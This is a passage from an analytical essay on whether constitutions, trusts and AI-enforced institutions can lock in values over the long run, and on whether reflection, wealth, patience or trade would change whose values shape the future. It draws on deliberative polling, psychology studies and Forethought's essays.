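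The rest of the Constitution has also become harder to change in practice. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* counts fifteen amendments in the first third of the Constitution's history, seven in the second and five in the third. Even so, the original bargain may not have stayed intact, because courts can change how a clause works without changing its words.

When Germany's drafters wrote the Basic Law of 1949, they tried to put some principles beyond the reach of any majority. They did so because in 1933 the Reichstag had used the two-thirds majority required for constitutional changes to let Hitler's government make laws without it. In the English text from Germany's Federal Ministry of Justice and Consumer Protection, Article 79(3) rules out amendments affecting the division of the country into states, the states' participation in principle in making laws, or the principles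 in Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity and democracy.

The clause leaves room for change within the principles it protects. For example, three south-western states could merge in 1952 because the clause requires Germany to have states but does not protect any particular one. Article 146 also provides that the Basic Law will lapse if the German people freely adopt a new constitution. German courts have been willing to review amendments against Article 79(3), so it has some legal force. But most Germans have supported its principles since 1949, so the clause's long survival is little evidence of what would happen if a large and determined majority turned against them.

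Drafters often use such clauses after a war or a dictatorship. *Eternity Clauses in Post-Conflict and Post-Authoritarian Constitution-Making* notes that the clauses are meant to protect the core of a political deal, such as a limit on presidential terms. The parties then have good reason to want firm guarantees, but they have had little time to learn how they will live together.

### Binding other people

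In 1979 Jon Elster suggested that regular elections could be seen as a way for the electorate to protect itself from its own impulsiveness. He took this back in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), writing that "obviously, no electorate ever did anything of the kind". The framers of a constitution mostly constrain other people, including their rivals and later generations, whereas Ulysses had himself tied up. Elster also thinks that no group in society has the special claim to speak for the whole that a person's planning self may have.

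Elster also doubts whether constitutions can bind anyone. Ulysses relied on ropes and a crew, but a society has little outside itself to rely on. Elster mentions the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank as partial exceptions, though they can only make it more costly for a country to break a commitment. A constitution that is too hard to amend may become a "suicide pact" in an emergency, but one that is flexible enough to avoid this may no longer stop people from doing what its framers feared.

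Rothwell thinks Elster conceded too much. In Rothwell's view, Elster had built a model of how one person copes with weakness of will and then treated it as a definition of commitment. People can have commitments they never chose, and Rothwell argues that a constitution can bind them without restraining them the way a rope does.

This may answer whether later generations can be committed at all, but it doesn't explain why they would comply. A society can turn against a commitment without anybody changing their mind, as its supporters die and are replaced by people who never supported it. Elster wrote in 1979 that later generations have no obligation to feel bound by earlier ones, and no right to bind those who follow.

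Later generations may still comply with an early commitment because each person expects the others to. Most drivers in France keep to the right without feeling any loyalty to whoever chose that side, since a driver who switched alone would crash. A constitution may be stable partly for the same reason. This stability can disappear quickly if people start to expect enough others to stop complying.

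### Trusts and the dead

Courts have long resisted attempts by private founders to control property after their death. Under the traditional English rule against perpetuities, a gift in a private trust was void unless it was certain to take effect, if at all, within 21 years of the death of someone alive when the trust began. A landowner could therefore decide who would inherit an estate for only about a century. Many American states have since relaxed or abolished the rule, so some family trusts there can last for centuries.

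English courts also allow the beneficiaries to end a trust early, whatever its founder wanted, if they are all adults, all agree and together own everything in it. American courts have often refused to allow this when it would defeat an important purpose of the founder. That purpose can therefore bind beneficiaries who all want to end the trust, even after the founder has died and can no longer be persuaded or paid to release them.

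Charitable trusts can last indefinitely in both countries. Stephen Girard, a Philadelphia banker who died in 1831, left a fortune for a school for poor white orphan boys. The trustees kept applying his racial condition after many people had rejected it, and the school excluded black children until 1968, when federal courts forced it to admit them after more than a decade of litigation.

Courts can redirect a charity's money if its purpose has become impossible or impractical, but they are much less willing to do so just because somebody has found a better use for it. Beryl Buck left oil shares to benefit Marin County, a wealthy area of California, and their value grew from roughly $10 million to several hundred million. A foundation asked a court for permission to spend some of the money elsewhere in the region, where needs were greater, and the court refused in 1986. Only Buck had the authority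 to release the money, and nobody could say whether she would have agreed.

### An enforcer that doesn't forget

All these arrangements rely on people, who die and are replaced by people with other ideas. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that artificial general intelligence could remove this limit. They claim that, with such systems, people could preserve a detailed description of their values for a very long time without losing information. With enough investment, people could also build institutions of AI systems that faithfully pursued those values until something outside stopped them or those values required them to stop. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, they argue, it could last for millions of years or more.

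The main support for the first claim is that computers can copy digital information exactly and compare the copies. Suppose three copies of a file each have an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of an error at a given point. If the system repairs any copy that disagrees with the other two, it will fail only when at least two are wrong, which happens about three times in a million. More copies, stored far apart, would reduce the risk further.

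Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes how a dominant power could use AI to enforce a constitution. It would train an AI system to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it, then make every military and police robot obey that system. Later versions of the system might drift as they learned, so the power would store copies of the original in many places and reload it from time to time to check them. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton, instead of the Supreme Court, what the US Constitution means. Two rival countries could enforce a treaty in much the same way if each could verify that the other's systems were loyal to the treaty.

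Aston and Barrow would then have an enforcer that could not go bankrupt or lose the terms of their agreement. Either party, if it still profited from the deal, could hold the other to it for as long as the enforcer ran. If both wanted to leave, they would need to have written that option into the enforcer's goal.

Advanced technology might also prevent the parties from changing their minds. Forethought's essay suggests that people may become able to edit their own beliefs and preferences, so a zealot could make their faith immune to evidence. Rulers could design later generations to approve of the regime, or live indefinitely and remain in power. Commitments would then last without enforcement because nobody would want to break them.

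The essay therefore uses the broader definition of lock-in from *AGI and Lock-In*, which is a sharp fall in uncertainty about how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run. This definition includes rule by an immortal dictator who could change course but never will.

### How strong is the argument?

The argument assumes that people can build such systems and reliably give them the goals they intend. If they get the goals wrong, the systems might preserve something nobody chose. The argument also assumes that no outsider is strong enough to interfere. According to Forethought's essay, this could happen if one group dominates the world, or if defence becomes so much easier than attack that every group can keep what it has. For example, if star systems are easy to defend, whoever settles them first might hold them indefinitely.

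One objection is that almost nothing in history has stayed fixed for long. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball is unpredictable while the wheel spins but still comes to rest in one slot. He thinks death, new inventions and foreign rivals have caused much of the change so far, and that advanced technology could remove or weaken all of them. The analogy explains why past upheaval doesn't rule out future stability, but whether to expect stability depends on how many of those causes would disappear.

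Rulers might not need the full technology at the start. Forethought's essay describes a world government that secures power for ten years, uses that time to secure another twenty, then uses those to secure forty more. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the government has a 90% chance of surviving each period, it has about a 35% chance of surviving ten periods (10,230 years) and about a 17% chance of surviving seventeen (about 1.3 million years), and it is certain to fall eventually. But if the risk halves each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, its chance of lasting forever is about 81%. Indefinite rule therefore requires the total risk in each period to keep shrinking quickly, even as the periods grow longer.

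The AI systems' own values might also change. Human values are spread across many habits and intuitions, and new experiences can shift them. If AI systems are similar, learning about a changing world might gradually alter what they pursue. Checking them against a stored copy of the original system would help, but someone would have to explain the new world to that copy before it could judge, and the explanation might influence its answer.

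Copies of the founders might also disagree with one another. In 1791, less than four years after the Constitutional Convention, Hamilton argued that the Constitution allowed Congress to charter a national bank, and Madison argued that it did not. In 1816, as president, Madison signed a law chartering one. A system could avoid such conflicts by always consulting the same copy of one founder. It would then preserve that founder's opinions as of a particular date, including opinions the founder later abandoned.

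Holden Karnofsky named lock-in as a weak point in his own case that this century could be the most important in history (*Weak point in “most important century”*, Cold Takes). He called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and said no in-depth technical report supported it, though he linked to informal notes by Riedel. *AGI and Lock-In* later provided much of the missing detail, but nobody has yet been able to test its main claims about institutions.

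MacAskill is not certain either. In his personal judgement, the variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI systems taking control. That would leave most of the variance unresolved. He also thinks the American founders may already have shaped the very long run. Their liberal values have survived in recognisable form for over two centuries, and they could last far longer if the United States led the development of superintelligence and built those values into institutions that AI systems enforced. The founders' influence would then depend on people more than two hundred years later deciding to keep the values they had inherited.

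## How far does reflection change values, and do people act on the result?

People can lose the values they inherited through reflection, when they examine those values and find them mistaken, or through persuasion, when someone who wants a particular result convinces them to change. Their values can also drift as they age, move or change jobs, without much thought on their part.

It is hard to tell afterwards whether people's values changed through reflection or outside pressure. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, gives the example of the Mormon Church, which endorsed polygamy until the US government pressed it to stop. In 1890 the Church's president announced a divine revelation against plural marriage. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy, and their disapproval may be sincere, but the change began with political pressure. Researchers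 who want to study reflection itself have to control what people read and hear before they change their minds.

### A weekend in Dallas

In September 2019, 526 registered voters from across the United States met in Dallas for a long weekend. The event, called America in One Room, was a deliberative poll, in which organisers survey a random sample of people before and after they discuss an issue. The voters read briefing papers vetted by experts with opposing views, talked in moderated groups of about 13, and questioned panels of experts who disagreed with one another. They privately rated 47 policy proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the event. A control group of 844 people answered the same questions without taking part.

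*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) focused on 26 proposals that sharply divided Republicans and Democrats. After deliberation, the parties moved closer on 22 of them, and 19 of these shifts were statistically significant. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%. Democratic support for giving every newborn a government-funded savings bond fell from 62% to 21%. The control group hardly changed. The average gap between the parties across the 26 proposals fell from about 3.9 points to 3.0, so about three-quarters of it remained.

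The organisers tried to encourage reflection and limit persuasion. Moderators hid their views, and nobody had to vote in front of the others. But many of the changes may have concerned means rather than values. For example, Democrats worried about the cost of some ambitious proposals, so they could have turned against the savings bond while caring just as much about poor children. The changes on immigration may have involved values more, since some participants had undocumented relatives or friends whose experiences became part of the discussion. Participants from each party also felt much warmer towards the other party by the end, which may have made its arguments more appealing.

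Most of the changes in opinion did not last. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) combines the answers on the 26 proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On immigration, the participants' average fell from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend, but ten months later it had risen back to 4.01. On the economy, it rose from 4.26 to 4.79, then fell back to 4.34. Perhaps a bitter election campaign undid well-considered conclusions, or perhaps the weekend was an unusual influence that faded when people went home. Someone who wants to defer to her reflective self would have to decide whether that means her views at the end of the weekend or the following summer.

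The participants' voting plans differed more from the control group's. A year after the event, participants favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points, compared with 3.8 points in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues think the weekend made people more politically engaged, and participants did follow the campaign more closely. But the control group was somewhat more conservative from the start, and its share of people with no education beyond high school was 11 points higher. When the researchers used the control group's answers to predict how similar participants would vote, some of the difference remained, mainly among people with moderate views. The weekend may therefore have changed some votes, but it probably doesn't account for the whole difference.

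### Changes people don't expect

The agent in the example with 60 and 100 thought there was a 60% chance that she would keep her present values. People may be bad at making such estimates. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, surveyed more than 19,000 adults, most of them through a television show's website. In the study of values, 2,717 people rated the importance of ten values, such as security and success. Some then rated them as they would have ten years earlier, and others as they expected to in ten years.

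People remembered more change than those ten years younger predicted. For example, 28-year-olds reported changing more since 18 than 18-year-olds expected to change by 28. The difference was smaller among older people but didn't disappear. Quoidbach and colleagues call this the end of history illusion, because people know they have changed a lot but think they have almost finished changing. In another study, 170 people said how much they would pay for a concert ticket. The average was $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years, but only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago in the coming week.

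Jarrett (2013), in *The "end of history illusion" illusion*, objects that Quoidbach and colleagues never followed anyone over time, so the older people may have misremembered how much they had changed. Quoidbach and colleagues had compared their personality results with a survey that tested the same 3,808 adults twice, about nine years apart. The change in that survey was close to what people remembered and larger than what they predicted. But the two surveys used different personality tests, and the researchers made no similar check for values. Jarrett also thinks the concert comparison was unfair, because people know whether an old favourite has since made bad albums.

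Berreby reports a statistical objection from the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg. People may expect to change without knowing how. Suppose someone has a 30% chance of changing each of five favourites, such as her favourite food and her favourite music, and the changes are independent. Her best guess for each one is that it will stay the same, yet there is an 83% chance that at least one will change. Ratings create the same problem. If she now rates security at 5 and is equally likely to rate it 3 or 7 in ten years, her best single forecast is 5. It will look as if she expects no change, though she is sure to move by two points. In symbols, with c for her rating now and X for her rating later:

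|E(X) − c| ≤ E|X − c|

The left side is the change implied by her best forecast, and the right side is the average change she should expect. So even people who forecast perfectly could seem to have the illusion. Quoidbach and colleagues partly avoided this by asking another 1,163 people directly how much they had changed, or would change, as a person. The difference remained, so the illusion is probably real, but the study of values doesn't show how large it is.

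*A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) followed the same people over time, tracking 155 college students for a year and 203 graduating students for four months. Across measures of personality, values and performance on a quiz, the students changed more than they had predicted, by an average of 0.72 standard deviations. Ellenberg's objection applies here too, and random variation in people's answers also looks like change.

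The study's results on the direction of change are more convincing, because random ups and downs tend to cancel out. The researchers treated higher ratings as improvements because a separate group had mostly said it would welcome them. Students predicted 0.22 standard deviations more improvement than occurred. In the one-year study, participants whose personality ratings fell had predicted a rise of nearly 4 points out of 100, but their ratings dropped by an average of 12. The young Russian who feared his ideals would fade was therefore unusual in expecting to get worse.

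Expecting stability can still be reasonable. In *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits*, adults aged 18 to 40 thought they had become more open and extraverted but didn't expect further change, which broadly fits what psychologists know about how those traits develop. However, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) found in *Personality traits are less stable than people think* that 887 Americans rated personality as changing less over a lifetime than almost anything else they were asked about. In data on 166,971 people in four countries, though, average personality traits changed about as much as income or life satisfaction, and often more.

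These studies measure how people's values drift. The results give people a reason to be less confident that their values will last, but they don't justify deferring to the later values, because nobody asked the participants to examine their values.

### Philosophers and the runaway boxcar

*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) found that the order in which moral philosophers read pairs of imaginary cases affected their judgements as much as it affected other people's, even though they examine values for a living. One pair consisted of Switch and Push. In Switch, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In Push, the only way to save the five is to push a man into the boxcar's path. People who read Push first tend to condemn both acts, while people who read Switch first often accept diverting the boxcar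 and still condemn pushing the man.

The order also seemed to affect which principles philosophers accepted. According to the doctrine of double effect, it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a foreseen side effect. Schwitzgebel (2012) reports that 62% of philosophers who read Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who read Push first. When the researchers also varied the order of a second pair of cases, the difference grew to 70% against 28%.

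In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested 497 philosophers and 921 other academics. They told half the participants to consider opposing arguments and other versions of each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. This group typically spent 98 seconds on the first case, compared with 49 for the others. Among all participants, 24% rated the trolley problems Push and Switch as equally good or bad if they read Switch first, and 45% did so if they read Push first. The researchers found no sign that expertise or extra thought reduced this order effect.

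The extra thought changed people's answers. Those told to reflect gave both boxcar cases the same rating 39% of the time, compared with 54% for those who answered without the instructions. But the order of the cases influenced the people told to reflect just as much as it influenced the others.

This time, however, the order did not affect whether philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect. About 60% endorsed it either way. There is therefore only weak evidence that order changes principles. There is stronger evidence that it changes judgements about cases, and Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* reports that later research has confirmed this effect. A minute or two is also very little time for reflection. A philosopher who thought for a year might overcome her first reaction, or she might build a theory to defend it.

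### Would longer reflection bring people together?

Forethought's essay argues that most people with power are unlikely to eventually accept the correct view of what makes the future good and want to act on it, even if no early lock-in prevents this. People now agree on the value of health and wealth, the essay argues, largely because these help with almost any goal. Once people have plenty of both, they may disagree about what to do with them. One person may want endless bliss, and another a life in which she achieves her aims.

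The authors compare reflection to a partly random walk. Two people who start at the same spot will still be close together after ten metres, but after 100 miles, a slight difference in direction can leave them far apart. People today may agree as much as they do because they have barely started reflecting. In the future, they might also alter their own minds or take advice from AI systems with different training, which could lead them to very different values.

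The walkers keep drifting apart unless something pulls them back. Suppose two people start together on a line and each repeatedly takes one step left or right at random. After n steps, the typical gap between them is √(2n), which is about 14 steps after 100 and 141 after 10,000. If both also move a tenth of the way back towards their starting point before each step, the typical gap levels off at about 3 steps. The voters in Dallas started far apart and moved closer, so something may have pulled them together, at least for that weekend.

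If moral realism is true, the moral facts might provide this pull. The authors think realism makes agreement more likely, but expect the correct view to seem strange or even alien to most people. If moral beliefs motivate people by themselves, people may avoid learning a truth that would demand too much of them, much as they avoid lectures about giving to charity. Otherwise, they may accept the truth and do nothing about it. This argument depends heavily on the truth being unwelcome, which is hard to judge without knowing what the truth is.

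If moral anti-realism is true, there is no independent moral truth for people to converge on and, as Carlsmith argues, no neutral way to choose how to reflect. One person may trust her intuitions where another prefers a simpler theory. Even two people who decide to maximise happiness would have to agree on what happiness is, which experiences are best, and what kinds of brain or machine produce them most efficiently. The authors see no reason to expect people who reflect separately to reach the same answers.

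The essay sets a demanding standard because it assumes that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. Many agreements require much less. For example, Aston and Barrow could agree on how to use an island without agreeing on the best possible experience.

### Would people listen to their wiser selves?

Even if people knew what they would value after reflection, they might not act on it. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone buying a birthday present for their partner who suspects that years of ethical thought would convince them to spend the money on strangers instead. That person will probably still buy the present. Others might allow only reflection that leaves their religion or politics intact, much as politicians choose advisers who already share their outlook, and some would remain self-interested.

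The paper speculates that most people today would reject the idea of reflecting on what is good, expect it not to change their views, or see their idealised self as unpleasantly alien. It offers no survey to support this, though research on the end of history illusion makes the second reaction plausible. Explaining the idealised self's reasons to them might not help much, which the paper compares to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

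This problem is worst when someone learns only the result of reflection. A person who goes through the process herself may come to care about different things along the way, so she doesn't need to defer to values she doesn't share. For example, the Republicans in Dallas who stopped wanting to cut refugee numbers had changed their own minds. A computer might simulate a million years of a person's reflection in an afternoon, but its report would influence her only if she already wanted to defer to the simulated self.

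### Would wealth make people more generous?

Some people hope that great wealth will bring more altruism even without much change in values. People usually value a tenth house less than their first, but an altruist may value saving a tenth life as much as saving the first. Suppose a woman always values a dollar given away at 1, and values an extra dollar spent on herself at $1 million divided by what she already spends on herself. She will spend the first $1 million on herself and give away the rest, which is half of a $2 million fortune and 99% of a $100 million fortune.

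Forethought's essay accepts this reasoning but points out that altruism isn't the only desire that may never be satisfied. People might want ever more years of bliss, more copies of themselves or more galaxies to own. Suppose the woman also likes collecting land, and each dollar she spends on it is worth 1.1 to her however much land she owns. She will spend about $909,000 on her other personal wants and everything else on land, leaving nothing for charity. A very rich person will therefore spend most of her money on whichever desire fades most slowly, even if she has never examined it.

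Billionaires already have more than they can easily spend on themselves. They own about $16 trillion, which would produce $800 billion a year at an assumed real return of 5%. They give away about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6% of that income. The authors treat this as weak evidence that wealth alone won't make people much more altruistic.

The 6% figure depends on the assumed return, and would be about 10% with a return of 3% and 4.5% with a return of 7%. More importantly, billionaires reinvest much of the other 94% rather than spending it on themselves, and some may give it away later. If they spent $100 billion a year on themselves, a third of their total spending would go to philanthropy. Billionaires may also be unusual, since people who give generously early on are less likely to become billionaires. The 6% figure shows that great wealth doesn't quickly lead to great giving, but it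 is much weaker evidence of what the same people would eventually do with their money.

### How much disagreement is about facts?

The case for optimism is stronger if people disagree mostly about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Others make mistakes in reasoning that they would recognise once somebody pointed them out. Advanced AI advisers could correct many errors of both kinds, and Forethought expects AI eventually to be better at ethical reasoning than any person. Much of the apparent conflict over values might then disappear.

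The Dallas weekend gives this view some support, because balanced information and discussion removed about a quarter of the gap between the parties in a few days. Better advice over a longer period might remove more. But in earlier deliberative polls that tested the parts of the process separately, people who received only information changed their opinions little or not at all. Advisers would probably have to argue with people as well as inform them, and a brilliant adviser who did this for years could also steer them. Even perfect advice about the facts might leave Aston and Barrow disagreeing about whether a forest matters apart from its use.

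### Degrees of instability

Almost any preference might change under some conditions, so it is more useful to ask how likely a preference is to change, over what period and through what process. The process can also affect the direction of the change. Fishkin and colleagues describe the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's "law of group polarization", according to which discussion tends to make people more extreme when most of the arguments they hear favour one side. The voters who moved closer together in Dallas might have moved further apart if each party had met separately.

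Suppose the agent with a 60% chance of still favouring use A has an 80% chance if she reads the case for A first and 40% if she reads the case for B first. If a coin toss decides the order, her chance is 60%, but anyone who chooses the order can raise or lower it by 20 points. Another agent may have a 60% chance in either order, because her view depends on whether fish feel pain and she expects to find out. The second agent has a better reason to wait, since her later view will depend on something she already thinks is relevant. The first agent should find out who will choose her reading order before she leaves the decision to her later self.

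## Should forecasts of the long run use present or idealised preferences?

Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether an agent's resource will be put to use A or use B. If the agent has already committed to A, her later views make no difference. If she intends to reflect before deciding, the forecaster should try to predict what she will conclude. If a rival is about to seize the resource, neither her current nor her idealised preferences matter much. People who study humanity's long-run future disagree about which of these situations it most resembles.

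### Three rival forecasts

The forecast based on idealised preferences assumes that people will eventually reflect and act on their conclusions. Forethought compares this with powered flight. Very few ways of shaping metal produce something that flies, but aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. Likewise, people who work out what they most value might achieve it even if very few possible futures contain it. Surprisingly many readers of Forethought's drafts thought even a global dictator would have a good chance of discovering what makes the future valuable and pursuing it.

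People can keep correcting their mistakes over time, which seems to support forecasts based on idealised preferences, but they can also make a mistake permanent. If each generation has a 5% chance of correcting a particular mistake for good, the mistake has less than a 1% chance of surviving a hundred generations. If each generation also has a 5% chance of making the mistake permanent, the two events are equally likely to come first, so the mistake has about an even chance of lasting forever.

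Forecasters who rely on current preferences expect people to make the permanent choices early. People have to settle who owns what, who can vote and what powerful AI systems will obey before they can spend centuries reflecting in safety, and those choices may be hard to change later. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi quotes John Adams, who wrote in 1787 that American institutions "will not wholly wear out for thousands of years". Adams added that if they started wrong, only an accident could return them to the right path.

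Both forecasts assume that somebody's preferences will decide the outcome. Assadi doubts this. He describes what he calls an evolutionary future, in which competition leads to an outcome that hardly anyone would have chosen. His main example is the rise of agriculture. Farmers could feed more people from the same land than hunter-gatherers could, so they tended to win conflicts over territory, even though early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers. Most people would probably have rejected farming if they could have chosen for everyone, but no one could make that choice.

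*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) applies similar reasoning to space. If nothing travels faster than light, selection may eventually determine how colonists behave at the frontier. Those who stop to enjoy a star system will fall behind those who use it to launch more ships. Competition could also change what the competitors want. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) explores futures in which unguided evolution keeps producing complex, intelligent organisations but gradually eliminates things that people care about.

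Competition may have such effects in the future even if it seems too weak to have them today. Assadi points out that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, even though it is generally safer and the restrictions probably make their economies less competitive. But he thinks countries' freedom to adopt such policies may be temporary. If economic growth reaches a limit and populations keep growing, people may again have little to spare beyond what they need to survive. Rapid technological change also keeps altering which practices are advantageous, so selection has little time to favour any of them, but it will have much more time if technology stops changing.

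According to Assadi, people could stop this process in three ways: a world government could ban harmful but advantageous practices, states could coordinate closely enough to do the same, or defence could become so strong that communities could safely ignore their rivals. If each has a 40% chance of happening when the ones before it fail, the chance that all three fail is 0.6³, or about 22%. To get that below 1%, each would need a chance of about 78%. The chance that all three fail is a minimum for the probability of an evolutionary future only if competition is then certain to decide the outcome, which Assadi finds plausible but does not prove.

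### Combining the forecasts

The forecasts can each be right about some of the world's resources. Suppose the owners of 70% of all resources now hold a value P, such as the belief that forests matter apart from their use, and 20% would hold it after reflection. If people commit half of all resources before they reflect and let reflection govern the rest, P's share will be

0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 45%.

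Some owners may keep their resources uncommitted but still never act on the results of reflection, for the reasons Forethought gives. If this applies to half the uncommitted resources, three-quarters of the total is used according to current preferences, and P's share rises to 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 57.5%.

| Committed before reflection | Uncommitted part whose owners ignore reflection | P's share |
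|---|---|---|
| None | None | 20% |
| Half | None | 45% |
| Half | Half | 57.5% |
| All | None left | 70% |

P gets a majority if current preferences govern more than 60% of resources. If competition determines how people use a fifth of all resources, and none of that fifth goes to P, P's share in the third row falls from 57.5% to 46%.

The 45% is an average, and it may not describe any likely outcome. "Half committed" could mean that people separately bind half of what they own, or that there is a 50% chance of a single treaty that binds everything. In the second case, P ends up with either 70% or 20%, so a forecaster who predicts 45% is certain to be wrong by 25 points.

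The model also assumes that the people who commit early are typical. Suppose P's holders commit 60% of their resources and everyone else commits about 27%. The total committed is still half, but P's share is now 0.42 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 52%. Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, gives a reason to expect such differences. People who care about the distant future and know that reflection might change their values have good reasons to avoid drastic, irreversible action. People with short-term goals may be less hesitant, and can still shape institutions for centuries while pursuing those goals. Early commitments could therefore overrepresent the values of people who have thought least about the long run.

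### Selling the distant future cheaply

Owners can also sell, which the model leaves out. Suppose a hundred people own equal shares of a valley that nobody can reach for a century. Ninety would like it to stay wild, but they care little about what happens after they die, and each would sell for anything above $1,000. The other ten want the valley farmed. They care about the next century as much as this one, and value each share at $50,000. If they offer $2,000 a share, they can buy out the other ninety for $180,000, or $18,000 per buyer. The valley will then become farmland, although nine-tenths of its original owners preferred wilderness.

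The outcome follows from the owners' current preferences, but a forecaster has to consider how much the owners care as well as what they favour.

Suppose thirty years later the sellers have reflected and come to care about the distant future as much as the buyers do. They still want wilderness, and now think each share is worth $50,000. The buyers value the shares just as highly, so the sellers would have to pay more than $50,000 for something they sold for $2,000, and most will have spent the $2,000. Someone forecasting from the sellers' idealised preferences would have predicted that the valley would stay wild, and would have been wrong because of a sale the sellers made willingly and later regretted.

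The sellers could have asked for more, but only as much as the buyers had. If each buyer owned $40,000, the ninety sellers could not have got more than about $4,400 a share. The buyers also run a risk, because they need courts to respect the sale for a hundred years. If the sellers' descendants can vote and outnumber the owners nine to one, they may tax the valley or take it back.

Differences in attitudes to risk could have the same effect. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* considers people with linear preferences, who value a thousandth galaxy as much as their first. They would trade one nearby star for a 50% chance of three distant ones, which aliens may already occupy. Someone content with one star would prefer the nearby one. If many people make this trade, those with linear preferences will own most of the stars on average, and according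 to the essay, they will probably end up with most resources.

The date of a bargain therefore matters a great deal. Forethought notes that people who bargain now might be satisfied with comforts and security, which they still lack. Once they are very rich, they will have all the comforts they want and may compete for galaxies like everyone else. This gives patient buyers a reason to bargain early, though people who might later become buyers have a reason to wait.

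### Do patient values win in the end?

Patient people may also gain influence without buying anyone out, because they save more. The philosopher Frank Ramsey conjectured that the most patient households would eventually own all of society's capital. Mitra and Sorger (2013) proved this for a model economy with a fixed number of households that cannot borrow. In their model, the most patient household owns all the physical wealth after some finite time.

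People without capital can still earn wages. They also benefit when others save, because extra capital is less useful without more workers to use it, so it tends to lower returns and raise wages. *Capital in the 22nd Century* argues that full automation would end this protection, since robots can keep producing without workers. It predicts that, unless governments redistribute wealth or large shocks destroy it, nearly everything will go to those who are richest when automation arrives, or to their heirs, and among them to those who save most and invest for the long run.

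Patient savers could take a long time to accumulate most of the world's wealth. Suppose wealth earns 5% a year, and one family reinvests all of its income while everyone else reinvests 80%. The family's fortune grows by 5% a year and the others' by 4%. If the family starts with 1% of the world's wealth, it will own half after about 480 years. Forethought points out that patient values in general may never win out if people make the most important decisions soon and those decisions persist.

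Even in theory, the more patient don't always come to dominate. *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation* (Bouché and Pakhnin, 2025) shows that less patient people can keep some of the capital when new people arrive with no wealth. Public debt, a tax on wages or a subsidy for capital can shift an economy to this outcome from Ramsey's, in which the most patient own all the capital. *Evolution of Impatience* gives an example with two populations in which cooperation depends on threats of punishment, and evolution favours impatience in one of them.

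Impatient people may also act first. Trammell's *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* studies people who pay for a shared good but discount the future at different rates. In the simplest cases, only impatient people pay at first, and only patient people pay later. A patient person with a small share of the budget does far better by staying patient than by acting as impatiently as the others. But if the binding choices come early, patient people may still be saving when impatient people pay to influence those choices.

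Even if patient people end up with the most influence, they can use it to pursue almost any goal. Crawford examines the AI researcher Paul Christiano's argument that the future will probably be good because those who care most about it will have the most influence over it. In Crawford's model, people who care about the distant future and broadly share Christiano's values start as 1% of the population. If their views spread 50% faster than the views of people who care only about the short term, they make up about 60% after ten periods.

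Crawford then adds a group of fanatics, who care just as much about the distant future but want something terrible. They start as 0.2% of the population, and their views spread 20% faster than those of Christiano's allies. The allies grow to just over 20% of the population, then fall to about 1% by the twentieth period. Crawford admits that fanatics are unlikely to keep such an advantage permanently. Fanatical movements have grown quickly in times of fear, but careful people may be better at achieving their goals and more willing to cooperate. He concludes that nobody has a principled way to put precise probabilities on which group will win.

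### What a minority can buy

Small groups can get most of what they want without outgrowing everyone else. Forethought imagines a multimillionaire who wants to own every known Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. Some museums and sentimental owners will refuse to sell, but he can probably buy most of the coins with a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, because hardly anyone else wants them as much.

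Suppose most people want a pleasant, recognisably human civilisation, and a minority of utilitarians wants as much happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy within reach, and both groups would get nearly everything they hoped for. A forecaster who divided the future among views in proportion to their supporters would badly underestimate what the utilitarians would get.

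Forethought considers trade of this kind the most likely route to a future that achieves most of its possible value. Such trade doesn't require most people to reach the right moral view, as long as some meaningful fraction does, perhaps as few as one in a million weighted by power. AI could also remove some of today's obstacles to moral trade by finding deals that people would miss and making contracts that nobody can break.

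Some groups could share resources instead of dividing them. If one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, they could create a society whose members are both blissful and wise. But the gains shrink when both groups have linear preferences and precise aims. Forethought gives the example of Annie and Bob, who both value worship but believe in different gods. No act of worship can serve both gods, so Annie and Bob have less to offer each other than either could offer Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment.

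Altruists with ambitions on this scale would therefore compete mainly with other people who want as many galaxies as possible. Forethought guesses that altruists are about ten times as common among such people as in the whole population. If one person in 1,000 were an altruist of the right kind, altruists would make up about 1% of those competing for distant galaxies. That is much better than 0.1%, but they would still get far less than most of the universe. The advantage could disappear if great wealth gives many selfish people linear preferences too.

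### How bargaining can go wrong

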